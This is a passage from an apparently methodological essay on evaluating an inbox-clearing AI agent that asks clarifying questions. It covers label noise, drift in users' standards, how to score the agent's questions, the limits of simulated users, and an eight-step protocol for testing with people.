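The error rate varies between emails, though. At the 13% error rate estimated earlier for intermediate items, a perfect agent would score 87% on borderline emails, agent B's score would fall from 90% to about 80%, and agent A's would stay at 50%. The evaluator should therefore make this correction separately for easy and borderline emails.

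An easier remedy is to ask for a third label only where the first two differ, and take the majority. With 100 test emails and 90% agreement, ten extra labels reduce the error rate in the answer key from 5.3% to about 0.8%.

Both calculations fail if the errors aren't independent, for example because the user remembers the first answer. Tiredness also causes errors. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) cites warnings from the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff that repeated labelling encourages carelessness and lower standards. Using a short list and leaving a week or more between rounds should reduce both problems. Researchers rarely repeat labels. According to *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language-processing research report checking whether annotators agree with themselves.

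### Learning the line or moving it

If the user's standard has drifted, the later labels should normally count, and taking a majority vote would be wrong. If the user has really changed their mind about ten of 100 emails, an agent that follows the new standard perfectly scores 90% against the old labels and 100% against the new ones.

The direction of the changes helps distinguish drift from noise. If errors are independent and equally likely, changes from "delete" to "keep" should be about as common as the reverse, however much of the inbox is promotional. Noise alone would split ten changes nine to one, or more unevenly, only about 2% of the time. The evaluator should also look at each kind of email separately, because a user who has become stricter about shops and more lenient about charities may show no overall shift.

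In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators' standards probably drifted. They rescored 250 texts for subjectivity, and their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other but only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores. If their standards had stayed fixed and only random error had changed their scores, they would be unlikely to agree more with each other than with themselves.

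An agent's questions can also change where users draw the boundary. To detect this, the evaluator can randomly assign users either to answer the agent's questions or to spend the same time reading their email without being questioned, and have both groups label the held-out emails before and after. Suppose the control group changes 10% of its labels and the questioned group changes 18%, mostly towards "delete". The questions then account for the extra eight percentage points. If the agent also matches the later labels much better than the earlier ones, part of its apparent success comes from users' labels having moved towards its own.

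The first round of labelling may change how people judge later examples. *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?* reviews studies that test for this kind of effect with a Solomon four-group design, in which half of each group skips the first measurement. Comparing the two halves shows how the first round of labelling affected later judgements.

Such effects are probably small, so detecting them takes many people. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests of whether asking people about a future action changes what they do, and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. A later review, *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, found an effect of 0.14 for students and 0.05 for everyone else. These studies measured behaviour, so they are only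 a rough guide to judgements about email. An evaluator would need about 270 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.24 from the final labels alone. Comparing each person's labels before and after reduces that number, but a test with a dozen people per group would still miss most effects of this size.

A change in a user's category boundary isn't necessarily a fault, since the user may have thought of something new. The evaluator can show users the emails they changed their answers on, ask which answers they stand by, and check again some weeks later.

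### Scoring the questions

To measure the gain from each question, the evaluator can save a copy of the agent after each answer and have it sort the held-out emails. The gain is the fall in loss since the previous answer. Suppose an open question takes a minute and reduces the loss by 12, while a label question takes six seconds and reduces it by 2. The open question gains more per question, but label questions gain more per minute (20 compared with 12), at least until the useful cases run out. Li and colleagues' area-over-time measure also gives more weight to early gains. Evaluators should report the gain for the whole series too, since a single answer can be useless on its own.

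A good question doesn't help if the agent misuses the answer. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) therefore measures both the share of questions that were the right ones to ask and the share that were right and led to progress. Asking more questions doesn't reliably help. In the software tasks in *Asking What Matters* (2026), success levelled off as the agent asked more questions, and the user could answer a smaller share of them.

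A question is needless if no answer to it could have changed what the agent did. The evaluator can test this by rerunning the agent with each possible reply. A question that merely confirmed the agent's guess may still have been worth asking, because the other reply would have saved 40 receipts. Existing benchmarks use simpler signs:

- *LHAW* (2026) flags questions that repeat earlier ones or ask for something the request already states.
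- *When and What to Ask* (2026) measures how often a model keeps asking after the user has settled everything.
- *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) records how often the test has to force the model to stop asking and answer.

The easiest way to find questions the agent failed to ask is to check, for each wanted email it deleted, whether it had asked about that kind of email. *ClarEval* (2026) instead has experts list the points that need clarifying and measures the share that the agent's questions cover. For an inbox, that measure needs weights, because failing to ask about receipts matters more than failing to ask about emails from the dentist. The test should also include requests that need no question, as paired act-or-abstain tests do.

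An agent is calibrated if, for example, about 95% of the emails it rates as 95% likely to be promotional are promotional. Errors in the answer key distort this check. If 5.3% of the labels are wrong, an agent that is justifiably 99% sure will appear correct only 94% of the time. The evaluator should also compare the gain the agent predicted from each question with the actual gain, because an agent that overestimates the gain will ask too often.

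A good average can hide poor results for users who draw the category's boundary in unusual places, as in the model by Park, Donahue and Raghavan. To report those users' results separately, the evaluator needs everyone to label the same small set of emails, and can then pick out the people whose labels differ most from the majority's. Picking the people with the worst results instead would include some who did poorly only by chance.

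### What simulated users can stand in for

Simulated users cost far less than people, but they inflate agents' success rates. In the customer-service tasks that Zhou and colleagues studied, the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The success rate also depends on the choice of simulator. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent the same and changed only the model playing the customer, and the success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

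Seshadri and colleagues then gave people 18 of these tasks, chosen to range from easy to hard. Tasks that the agent had completed 60% of the time with a simulated user succeeded only 39% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks that had always failed in simulation, the agent succeeded 31% of the time with people. (Part of that second gap is built in, because a task chosen for having failed every time can only do better.)

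Simulators are better at ranking systems than at predicting what one person wants. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people compared four chatbots, and GPT-4o then played each person in the same experiment. On average, the simulated users ranked the chatbots almost as people did, but they picked a given person's favourite only 32% to 40% of the time. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and people's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the average correlation between a person's answers and the simulation's was only 0.20.

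Models predict a person's answers better when they have more information about that person. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), whose latest version uses the recent model Claude Opus 5.5, simulated 1,052 Americans. With only demographic details, the model matched 60.4% of their answers to a social survey. With a two-hour interview and other survey answers, it matched 72.8%, while people matched 79.5% of their own answers two weeks later. This is a large improvement, but the survey measured social attitudes. Nobody has shown that such an interview predicts how a person would classify charity mail.

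Simulators may be least reliable for the users an agent serves worst. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between success rates with simulated and real users was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

Better prompts haven't made simulated users behave like real ones. *AutoSim* (2026) found that a model simulating a search system's user wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Instructions and examples changed such statistics, but a classifier could still easily tell simulated conversations from real ones. Closing the gap required changing the model's weights. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compared simulations with about 1,000 real conversations and found that simulated users tend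 not to introduce the friction that real users do.

Agreement among several simulators isn't proof either, because they may share the same error, as *Wrong Together* (2026) points out. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. This suggests dividing the inbox agent's evaluation as follows.

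| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The agent asks before it permanently deletes anything | Simulated users or a script |
| One way of choosing questions beats another when answers are consistent | Simulated users, then a smaller check with people |
| The agent deletes fewer wanted emails in practice | Live users |
| People keep answering carefully and don't mind the questions | Live users |
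| The questions find the user's line without moving it | Live users and a control group |
| The agent works for people with unusual lines | Live users who have such lines |

### A protocol for the inbox agent

A full test could run as follows, on copies of real inboxes so that nobody loses anything.

1. Recruit people who want their inbox cleared and copy 1,000 emails from each. Before testing, fix the penalties (20 and 1) and a limit of five minutes of each person's time.
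2. Have several language models sort each inbox without asking anything. Hold out 50 emails on which they disagree and 50 on which they agree, and add 20 standard emails for everyone to label. At six seconds each, a round of labelling takes 12 minutes.
3. Assign people at random to the agent under test, an agent that asks about random emails, a rule they write themselves, or five minutes of reading email with no questions. Also run the no-question agent on every inbox, since it takes none of the user's time.
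4. Have half of each group label the test emails beforehand and everyone label them afterwards, without showing any system's verdict.
5. A week later, have everyone label them again. Check whether the changes mostly go one way. If they don't, get a third label wherever the last two differ. If they do, ask people which answer they stand by.
6. Calculate each method's loss, weighting the held-out emails to represent the whole inbox. Report borderline emails separately, beside the score a perfect agent would get.
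7. Report the gain per question and per minute, needless and missed questions, and calibration. Give the average loss for everyone and for the tenth of people whose labels on the standard emails are the most unusual.
8. Search the logs for any permanent deletion the agent made before the user had ruled on that kind of email, and count it as a failure even if the guess was right.

Even with a dozen participants, this test could reveal that an agent deletes receipts its users want, but it would need hundreds to show whether the questions had changed anyone's mind.
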